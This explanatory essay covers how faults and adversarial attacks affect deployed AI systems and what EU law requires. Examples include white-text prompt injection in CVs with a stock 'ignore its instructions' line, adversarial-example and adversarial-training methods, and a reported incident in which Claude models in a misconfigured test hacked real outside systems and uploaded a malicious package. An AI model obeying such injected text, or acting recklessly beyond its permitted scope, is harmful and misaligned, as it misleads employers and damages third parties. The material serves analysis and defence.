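# Faults and attacks in deployed AI systems: the legal duties, the standards and the limits of testing

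## Faults, attacks and the kinds of legal duty they trigger

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail for two broad reasons. A fault occurs when the system produces wrong results that nobody intended, because conditions changed, a component broke or the data were bad to begin with. An adversarial attack occurs when somebody exploits the way the system learns or processes its input to make it misbehave or reveal information. Companies that sell AI systems increasingly have legal duties to guard against both. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024, lists several kinds of attack in its binding text.

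### One program, two failures

A program that ranks job applicants has a fault if it misreads a CV because the layout is unfamiliar. For example, an employer uploads several hundred CVs, the program scores each one for how well it fits the vacancy, and a recruiter looks at the top twenty. One applicant's CV has two columns and a timeline graphic where the job history would normally be, a layout unlike anything in the training data. The program jumbles the dates, mistakes ten years of experience for a gap, and ranks a strong candidate near the bottom.

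Another applicant, less well qualified, adds a few lines in white type on a white background. A recruiter can't see them, but the software extracts them with the rest of the text, and the applicant's score rises. This is an attack. In a real case reported in The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), Louis Taylor, a recruiter in Britain, found a line at the bottom of an engineering candidate's CV that told ChatGPT to ignore its instructions and praise the applicant. He noticed it only because he had turned all the text black for review.

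Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company, and found hidden text of this sort in about 1% of them. More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instruction, only extra material such as lists of skills. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reported a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025. Some of that rise presumably reflects a growing number of applications, since Zhang and colleagues found that the share of CVs with hidden text spiked in 2024 and then fell slightly while applications kept increasing. The study by Zhang and colleagues is good evidence that people try this, but it doesn't show how often it works, because the researchers chose on ethical grounds not to test whether hidden text got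 anyone hired, and humans make the final screening decisions at hireEZ.

Kingery noted that some applicants may have downloaded a template that already contained the hidden text. Somebody put that text there on purpose, so it is still an attack, but the applicant is not the attacker and may not know about it. The program would respond to the file in the same way whether the applicant or someone else had added the text. Faults and attacks differ in the cause of the failure, which a provider often can't determine from the output. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, use the same distinction between unintended and intended causes to interpret Article 15 of the Act, which deals with faults in its fourth paragraph and attacks in its fifth.

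The distinction between faults and attacks matters because the two kinds of failure spread differently. Odd layouts appear as often as applicants happen to use them, so a test on a large, representative set of CVs gives a fair idea of how often the program will fail. Attackers deliberately look for ways to make it fail, and they need little knowledge or access to do so. Zhang and colleagues assume an applicant who controls every detail of their own PDF and knows that employers commonly use automated screening, but who cannot inspect the screening system or try inputs on it. Once a trick is known, thousands of people with no technical skill can learn it from online videos.

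### The model, the system and the companies behind them

The ranking program is a chain of parts. One piece of software extracts the text from the PDF. A model, which is a mathematical function with numbers that the developers have fitted to examples, turns the text into a score. Ordinary code then sorts the scores, and a screen shows the list to the recruiter. The system is the whole chain, and the model may be a fairly small part of it.

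Weaknesses and their remedies often lie outside the model. White text, for example, is invisible to a human reader, but the extraction step passes it to the model, which scores what it receives. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for such hidden text. One flags text that is tiny or nearly the colour of its background, then uses a language model to judge whether the passage looks like deliberate manipulation. The other compares the extracted text with an image of the page to find words that appear only in the text. hireEZ has built both into its production systems, and neither requires retraining the scoring model.

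The Act's main safety requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes recruitment software, rather than to the models inside them. A company whose model has a known weakness can therefore still comply if other parts of the system protect the model well enough. A product with an excellent model can also fail to comply because its text extractor is poorly built. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules.

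Who must protect the system depends on the definitions of provider and deployer in the European Commission's *Article 3*. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has another firm develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except for purely personal use. In the CV example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds a ranking tool for its own recruitment is both. If the software company licenses its language model from an AI laboratory, the laboratory is the provider of the model, and the software company is still the provider of the ranking system. An applicant is neither provider nor deployer, even if they attack the system.

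Most of the duties fall on the provider, which also defines the system's "intended purpose" in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider can therefore influence its own obligations. For example, it can choose to sell a tool only for ranking English-language CVs from engineers, which would have to handle fewer unfamiliar layouts than a tool for every vacancy in every language. This influence is limited because providers must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour.

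### Why a programmer cannot simply fix the bug

Payroll software follows rules written in advance. If the contract provides for time and a half after forty hours, a tester can pick any number of hours, work out the right pay by hand and compare it with the program's result. When the program is wrong, a programmer finds and corrects the faulty line, which fixes the error for every employee.

Developers use machine learning to score CVs because nobody can write down what score every possible CV deserves. They collect examples, say fifty thousand old CVs with the scores recruiters gave them. A training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, of which there may be billions, until the average gap between its scores and the recruiters' scores is small. That average covers only the examples. The model will also score a CV unlike any of them, but the training procedure does not guarantee that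 the score is sensible.

Repair is difficult for the same reason. No line of code deals with two-column CVs, so there is none to correct. The developers can add such CVs to the examples and train again, but this changes the same parameters that score every other CV. Fixing one layout may therefore lower the scores of another, and the developers have to test everything again. Attacks raise the same difficulty. Kingery quotes Neil Gong, one of the researchers on the hireEZ study, as saying that hidden commands would have been "completely effective" a few years ago. Models have since become better at resisting them. But there is no obvious reason why a model that ignores hidden commands would also ignore a hidden list of skills, which contains no command and looks like any other part of a CV once the extractor has processed it.

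Part of the problem is an ordinary bug. The extraction step is conventional code, and a short rule would make it drop white text on a white page. Applicants could then move the text outside the page boundary, or into a PDF layer that viewers don't display, and the programmer would write another rule. But no rule can fully account for how the scoring model behaves on input that nobody has tried yet.

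### Before sale, during use and after harm

The law can act on such a system at three points in its life. The AI Act focuses mostly on the period before sale, when the provider must design the system to meet a list of requirements and then show that it does, through a process called conformity assessment. For some products, an independent organisation known as a notified body examines the evidence. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment software, the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 43* has the provider check its own product against the requirements, with no outside assessor. Providers of biometric systems, such as those for facial recognition, need a notified body unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or an official substitute for them. The Commission has the power to extend outside assessment to the other categories later.

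A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. The Act is deliberately general, calling for an "appropriate level" of robustness and cybersecurity, which gives the engineers behind the ranking program very little practical guidance. A standard can supply the procedures and tests. Following it is voluntary, but, as Nolte and colleagues explain, a provider that does so gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities initially assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider that doesn't follow the standard has to demonstrate compliance without that presumption.

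The AI standards are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, names the delay in its recitals as one cause of a compliance burden "heavier than expected", along with slow preparation by national authorities. The regulation moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. As of December 2026, the provider of a CV-ranking program is therefore preparing for these duties but does not yet have to meet them.

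No assessment establishes that a system cannot fail. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and requires the provider to reduce risks until the residual risk, the risk that remains, is acceptable. Suppose the provider of the ranking program adds a check that sends unreadable layouts to a human. The check will still miss a few, and the provider can estimate how many by counting. The probability of an attack that uses a new way of hiding text is much harder to estimate, because it depends on what applicants think of and how fast the idea spreads. The provider must still judge both risks before it sells the product.

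Once the system is in use, the provider must keep collecting and reviewing experience with it, which the Act calls post-market monitoring, and must report serious incidents to the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A fault in a ranking program could fall into this last category, for instance if its handling of foreign CV formats amounted to unlawful discrimination by ethnic origin. The definition covers any "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to any of these results, whether or not an attacker caused it. Deployers also have duties in this period, chiefly to follow the instructions for use and monitor how the system performs.

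A system needs a new conformity assessment if it undergoes a "substantial modification" during use, which is roughly a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This matters for learned models because retraining, the standard way to repair them, can be such a modification. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

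After harm occurs, authorities can fine a company that breached its duties. The Act gives an injured person no right to damages, so compensation must come from other law. Someone injured by a faulty machine can sue the manufacturer under product liability rules. Those rules do not cover the lost chance at a job, so an applicant whom the ranking program wrongly ranked low would probably need to rely on anti-discrimination law. The employer's claim against the software company is largely a matter of contract.

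### How attacks moved out of "robustness"

In machine learning, robustness means stable performance under any disturbance, accidental or hostile. European policy began with much the same idea. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published voluntary ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, with seven requirements. One of these, "technical robustness and safety", covered resilience to attack as well as fallback plans, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020, which sketched possible legislation, still put errors and attacks under a single heading.

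The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act separated robustness from cybersecurity, according to Nolte and colleagues' history of the term. Robustness now meant resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, while a separate paragraph on cybersecurity covered manipulated training data and inputs designed to mislead a model. One of the proposal's explanatory recitals still described technical robustness as protection against malicious actions as well as the system's own limitations, although the next recital assigned attacks to cybersecurity. The legislators kept the division in Article 15 of the final Act. Engineers still use robustness in the broader sense, so what a computer scientist calls adversarial robustness is a question of cybersecurity under the Act.

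The label now has practical consequences. In July 2026 the legislators added a paragraph, included in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), on high-risk systems that fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. A system that fulfils certain conditions in that act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. A provider that takes this route with its ranking program does not have to show separately under Article 15 that the program resists the applicant's white text, but it still has to show that the program can handle a two-column CV.

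## Faults without an attacker: changed conditions, feedback loops and configuration errors

The two-column CV is a small case of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine. The new images may well be better, but they look different from the training images, and a diagnostic model fitted to the old ones may start to misdiagnose patients it would have diagnosed correctly a week earlier.

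### How an average hides a weak spot

Developers train a model on examples that cover a mix of conditions. Training reduces the average error over that mix, so a condition that makes up 5% of the examples has only a small influence on the result, and the model may handle it badly. Developers usually test the model on examples set aside from the same collection, so each condition has the same weight in the test score as in training. The mix can change once customers start using the system.

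Overall accuracy is a weighted sum over conditions:

accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here wᵢ is the share of use that falls under condition i, and aᵢ is the share of answers the model gets right under that condition. The weights wᵢ add up to 1.

Take a model that is right 99% of the time in common conditions and 70% of the time in rare ones. If rare conditions make up 5% of use, its accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.70, or about 97.6%. If they make up 30%, it is 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.70, or 90.3%. For every 10,000 uses, the errors look like this:

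| Share of rare conditions | Overall accuracy | Errors in common conditions | Errors in rare conditions | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.6% | 95 | 150 | 245 |
| 30% | 90.3% | 70 | 900 | 970 |

Errors roughly quadruple although the model has not changed. Even before the shift, 150 of the 245 errors occur in the rare condition, which makes up 5% of cases. This matters a lot if that condition is fog on a motorway or a group of patients with an unusual anatomy. Another model that was right 97.6% of the time in both conditions would get the same test score and keep it when the mix changed, but a buyer who sees only the average can't tell the two models apart.

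The obvious remedy is to report accuracy separately for each condition, but someone must think of the condition beforehand and collect enough examples of it. A random test set of 1,000 cases would contain only about 50 rare ones, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points on the 70% figure. If a condition occurs once in 10,000 cases, the test set would probably contain no examples of it.

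The accuracies can change as well as the weights. The new X-ray machine adds a condition for which nobody has measured the accuracy yet. The right answer can also change while the inputs look the same, for instance when an employer starts to value a skill it used to ignore. A provider that monitors incoming data has a decent chance of noticing new kinds of input. It can detect a change in the right answer only by comparing the model's outputs with what happened later, which could take years for a hiring decision.

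As Nolte and colleagues explain, researchers often measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on altered or shifted data. A smaller gap indicates a more robust model. In the example the gap is 29 points. A model that was right 70% of the time on both sets would have no gap, so the gap means little without the accuracy figures. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, point out that evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness to others. For example, an image classifier that copes with random noise still needs separate tests for blur and fog. They add that such evidence can go out of date after deployment, when the data, the model or the surroundings change.

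### Systems that change their own data

Sometimes the system causes the shift. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs influence the data it receives later.

Suppose the provider of the CV-ranking program retrains it every few months on the records of people whom employers hired. The first version ranks two-column CVs too low, so recruiters interview few of those applicants and hire even fewer. The next training set then contains hardly any successful employees with two-column CVs, and so little evidence that the low scores were wrong. The error may get worse with each round. Statisticians call this selection bias, because the system's choices determine which cases it learns from.

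A model that stays fixed after sale can also be part of a feedback loop if people change their behaviour in response to it. If applicants learn that long lists of skills score well, many will add one, and eventually the lists will no longer separate strong candidates from weak ones. Nolte and colleagues describe a similar effect in film recommendations, where viewers' tastes change in response to what the system suggests. The AI Act's explicit rule on feedback loops covers only systems that keep learning. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers of fixed systems may still have to address these loops, because the Act also requires consistent accuracy over the system's life. That seems right to me as far as the effect on users is concerned, because keeping the parameters fixed does not make them better off.

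An employer can weaken the loop by having recruiters interview a small random sample of low-ranked applicants and adding the results to the next training set. This takes recruiters' time, and most of the interviews will not lead to a hire. Testing before sale is of limited help because the loop has not yet produced its data.

### Back-up parts and fallbacks

Engineers protect ordinary machines against faults with redundancy (a second component that does the same job) and fallbacks (a simpler or safer mode that takes over when the main one fails). The Act mentions both as ways to achieve robustness. Both work less well for learned models than the usual calculations suggest.

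Suppose a provider runs two models on the same yes-or-no question and sends every disagreement to a person. An error gets through only if both models are wrong about the same case. Assume each model has the error rates from the example above, which average 2.45% when rare conditions make up 5% of use. If the models failed independently, both would be wrong in 0.06% of cases. But both models fail more often in the rare conditions. Even if their errors are independent within each condition, both are wrong in 0.01% of cases in common conditions and 9% in rare ones. That is about 0.46% of all cases, nearly eight times the first estimate. Once rare conditions reach 30% of use, the rate rises to 2.7%, which is higher than the error rate of a single model before the shift. Two models with the same training data will probably be wrong together even more often, because they also tend to fail on the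 same individual cases.

Passing unreadable layouts to a recruiter works as a fallback only if the ranking program detects them, and it may classify a jumbled CV as normal. Recruiters also have limited time. If a detector catches 80% of rare cases, recruiters have to read 4% of all CVs when rare conditions make up 5% of use, and 24% when they make up 30%. That is a sixfold increase in their workload when the employer most needs them to read carefully.

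Some systems have no obvious safe mode. A ranking program can stop safely, but a car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new danger.

### Waymo's construction zones

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, faced most of these problems in 2026. It described them in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. In six events on 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

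Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Failing to recognise an unusual arrangement of cones looks like distribution shift. Wrong priorities are a different kind of fault, which could occur even if the car perceived everything correctly. The company recalled 3,871 vehicles by updating their software. The update was meant to correct both problems and to slow a car down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. Waymo also expanded remote assistance for cars that enter one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

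The failures recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

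California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesperson told KQED that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). The ban will stay until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other markets. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

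By 21 November Waymo had issued two more recalls, according to Sinkewicz's *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (2026). Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers reports that this fault still had no fix on 30 November.

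Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the eleven autumn incidents. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). That figure doesn't contradict California's order. The crash rate is an average over all miles, and freeway construction zones make up a very small share of them, so a car could be far safer than a human driver overall but worse around road workers. The rate also excludes incidents without a collision, and the data stop before the autumn.

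Thirteen construction-zone entries led to the June update. Eleven closed-lane incidents followed it, so the update did not end such failures. It is impossible to tell whether it made them less frequent without knowing the number of freeway miles driven in each period.

### Recalls of medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. It linked 60 of them to 182 recalls, most often over diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

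Hospital conditions that developers had not tested could explain the early recalls, but the recalls are weak evidence for this because a measurement error can also come from a sensor or from conventional code. The absence of a recall does not show that the other 890 devices work well. Somebody has to notice a pattern of errors before a device is recalled, and a hospital may attribute a missed diagnosis to a difficult case.

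### A misconfigured test

Some faults begin with a wrong setting. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It was testing the models' hacking abilities and had told them that they were in a simulation. But a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

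The victims suffered an attack, but from the developer's side this was a fault, since the account attributes the failure to the test setup and the models' behaviour rather than to manipulation by an outsider. Anthropic partly blamed the network setting, but also judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. A correct setting would have kept the models away from outside systems, and a model that took the evidence seriously might have stopped by itself. The setting is much easier to check than the models' behaviour, so it makes sense to check it first, but relying on it alone leaves no backup if it is wrong.

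### How much the provider controls

Nolte and colleagues suggest that unintentional causes lie mainly within the provider's control, and that this may explain why the Act's wording is stricter on faults than on attacks. The cases only partly support this.

The people running the test controlled Anthropic's network setting, and Waymo controlled the priorities in its software. An earlier Waymo recall, over cars that passed stopped school buses, covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. One of the company's own updates therefore seems to have introduced the defect.

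Waymo doesn't control where road crews put cones, how police officers direct traffic, or the weather. The weather mattered in a May 2026 recall of 3,791 of its driving systems, which NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) describes. Many providers also depend on parts that other companies can change. Owotogbe and colleagues drew up 43 requirements for robustness audits from the research literature and asked 128 practitioners to assess them. The practitioners' comments led them to add one more, on external components and supply chains.

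A better argument for treating faults as easier to govern is that a provider can estimate their frequency by counting them, and a good repair should keep working while conditions stay the same, because road works, unlike attackers, do not adapt to a software update. But counting is slow when the conditions are rare, as it was for Waymo in the autumn, and the repair may cover fewer situations than its engineers thought.

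Some providers can also limit where a system operates, even if they can't control the conditions there. Waymo owns its cars and could take all of them off the freeway. A company that sells diagnostic software to hundreds of hospitals may have no such power, and it may not find out when one of them buys a new X-ray machine.

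## Attacks on inputs, training data and model secrets

An attacker can alter each X-ray image differently, choosing the change most likely to make the model wrong, whereas a new X-ray machine changes every image in roughly the same way, whatever the patient has. A model that is right 99% of the time on ordinary images may be wrong on almost all of them after such an attack, even though a doctor would see no difference. Other attackers tamper with the training data, or send a finished model inputs designed to reveal how it works and whose records it was trained on.

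### Small changes to an input

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far a model's output is from the right answer. To make an adversarial example, an attacker leaves the model's parameters alone and changes the input so that the loss becomes as large as possible. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, writes this as an optimisation problem, which in slightly simplified notation is:

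x† = argmax L(θ; x, y), over all x with d(x, x₀) ≤ ε

Here x₀ is the true input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and d a measure of distance. The limit ε keeps the altered input close to the original. Without it, the attacker could replace a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog, and "dog" would be the correct answer.

Researchers mostly use two distances to measure changes to an image. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, no colour value may change by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, the usual limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a big change to a few values can count the same as a small change to many.

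An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which way to change each colour value to raise the loss fastest. The attacker usually takes many small steps in that direction and pulls back any value that goes past the limit. An attacker without the parameters can try a transfer attack, which means building the example on a similar public model in the hope that it also fools the target.

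Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a set limit. Nobody can try every permitted alteration, so researchers measure accuracy against particular attacks. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have succeeded on more examples. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, uses a fixed set of four attack methods called AutoAttack so that its figures are at least comparable.

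### Training on attacked examples

The most successful defence in practice is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the standard formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], with no value of δ larger than 8/255

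The inner part finds the change δ to each training image that most increases the loss. The outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss on the changed images. Each adjustment makes the previous attacks outdated, so the procedure has to attack the images again at every training step. With the usual ten-step attack, a training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

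Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 RobustBench models published up to 2024 with ordinary models. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model gets 93.6% of clean images right and 75.28% of attacked ones. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of clean images right, but ordinary models usually get close to none right under this kind of attack, so 75% is a large improvement. The most robust model still gets about one attacked image in four wrong, including some it would get wrong without an attack.

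More computing power improves accuracy on attacked images only slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024 by training on 300 million synthetic images. From the results of many training runs, they predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time about 3,000 years. Humans also scored about 90% in a small test, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. So 100% is the wrong target, and some answers counted as errors on the leaderboard are reasonable. These images account for less than half of the gap between 75% and 100%.

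A robustness figure also applies only to the kind of change the researchers tested. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested models hardened against small changes to every pixel by altering 20 of the 1,024 pixels in each CIFAR-10 image. The accuracy of one model dropped to about 7%. Even a model trained against changes to a few pixels dropped to about 32%. Talluri (2026), who developed the *AUTO-ART* testing framework alone, found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness when leading models faced several kinds of change. A provider that advertises "75% robust accuracy" therefore tells customers very little unless it also states how the size of a change was measured and the largest change allowed in the test.

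### Guarantees for a neighbourhood

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change to the input within a given distance can alter the model's answer, even if the attack has not been invented yet. The best-known method is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

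The method wraps around any existing classifier. It makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and runs the classifier on all of them. The final answer is the class that comes up most often. If p_A is the probability of the top class under this noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up, the answer cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

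where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Take σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof uses the fact that when an attacker moves the input a short way, the new cloud of noisy copies mostly overlaps the old one. This overlap limits how much the classifier's votes can change. With two classes, a shift of length s can at worst reduce the top class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.3 leaves the top class with at least 75%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers the guaranteed share to 50%, where the other class could win.

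An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 is small. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, it allows a change of 163 steps out of 255 to a single colour value, or about 5 steps to each of 1,000 values. Spread over all 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224-pixel image, it allows less than half a step each. The usual ℓ∞ test on ImageNet, a much harder dataset with a thousand classes, allows every colour value to change by up to four steps. For an image of this size, the total change can reach an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1, more than nine times the certified radius.

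Larger radii need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. Certified accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying the same way, falls quickly on ImageNet:

| Method | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing (2019) | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Randomised smoothing (2019) | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
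| Randomised smoothing (2019) | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 0.14 | 57% | 41% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 1.0 | 41% | 22% |

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses no random noise. It presents a network whose score can't change by more than the distance the input moves. If the score is 0.3 above the point where the answer flips, no change smaller than 0.3 can flip it. This guarantee takes one run of the model and is certain, whereas smoothing estimates p_A from samples and so has a small chance of error. On CIFAR-10, the largest version reaches 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.14. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, it still does worse than smoothing did seven years earlier.

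Smoothing, however, takes about 2,000 model runs per image, according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026). The paper proposes a certificate that needs one run, plus 50 to choose the answer. In exchange, the certificate allows a limited share of wrong approvals, 5% in the main test. That limit applies on average over future inputs and is not guaranteed for any particular image or group of people.

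Even a full certificate guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, including when that answer is a wrong diagnosis from a misread scan. Unless someone has built a separate certificate for them, it also doesn't cover changes that are large by the chosen measure but wouldn't mislead a person, such as a sticker or a slightly different camera angle. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the method to models that take both pictures and text, but it certifies only the picture and acknowledges that its guarantees can't cover every way of altering an input. These certificates would be of little use to a provider of CV-ranking software, because a paragraph hidden in a CV isn't a small change in brightness, and plain written instructions can also mislead language models.

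### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Adversarially trained models are nearly always less accurate on clean inputs than ordinary models. In Bunzel's *VanillaBench*, the average gap runs from 3.5 points on the easiest of four benchmarks to 17.5 on the hardest. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterpart, each by about 0.4 points. For about half of the models, Bunzel had to use a baseline with a related design rather than the same one, so individual gaps are approximate, but the overall loss of accuracy is hard to doubt.

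Researchers disagree about whether the conflict between robustness and accuracy is a law or a shortcoming of current methods. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that it is unavoidable in a simple setting. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one feature of the input points to the right class 90% of the time and is too large for an attacker to alter. A hundred other features each lean so slightly towards the right class that any one of them is almost useless, but their average is right 99.9% of the time. An ordinary model will use the average. An attacker who can nudge each weak feature a little past zero reverses the average and makes the model wrong almost every time. A model that has to withstand this attack must ignore the weak features, which limits its accuracy to 90%.

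*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises research suggesting that real images do contain such patterns, which are useful for classification but easy to disturb. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a model's error under attack into two parts. Natural error comes from inputs the model gets wrong even without an attack. Boundary error comes from inputs it gets right but that lie close enough to another class for an attacker to change the result. The best CIFAR-10 model has about 6.4 percentage points of natural error and 18.3 of boundary error. The paper's training method, TRADES, has a setting that lets developers reduce boundary error by accepting more natural error.

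The opposing argument, reported in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), is based on the distance between classes. If every cat picture is more than 2ε away from every dog picture, zones of radius ε around the cat pictures do not touch those around the dog pictures. A classifier that gives every point in a zone the same label as the picture at its center is both accurate and robust. Researchers measured the distances in several image collections and found them large enough for the usual values of ε. Training methods have also improved somewhat. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports gains on both measures, although better adversarial training can narrow the gap to ordinary models without closing it.

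These positions conflict less than they seem to. The proof shows that some data force a trade-off, while the measurements suggest that common image collections may not. But knowing that a good classifier exists doesn't show how to find it from a limited number of examples. The human test by Bartoldson and colleagues also casts some doubt on the optimistic view. If a permitted change can turn a picture of a horse into something people no longer call a horse, the classes are closer together than the distances between the original pictures suggest.

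A provider choosing a model today has to give up some accuracy on clean inputs to gain robustness to attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model makes 640 errors per 10,000 clean images, while the best ordinary one makes 50. If the ordinary model fails on every attacked image and all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is the better choice only if attackers alter more than about 7% of the inputs. If a successful attack does ten times the harm of an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls below 1%. Whether hardening a model makes it safer therefore depends on how often people will attack it, which the provider usually has to guess.

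### Stickers on road signs

An attacker on the street has to print a pattern that works at different distances, angles and light levels, because they can't edit the pixels a camera produces. The car's software may also combine many frames before it acts. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled the sign recognition of a commercial car in real driving. For years, most other research tested academic models.

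*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented at a security conference in February 2025) reports tests of three published attacks on four popular cars from model years 2023 and 2024. All three attacks use stickers meant to stop a car from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two public AI models. They tested 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign, with three drives for each.

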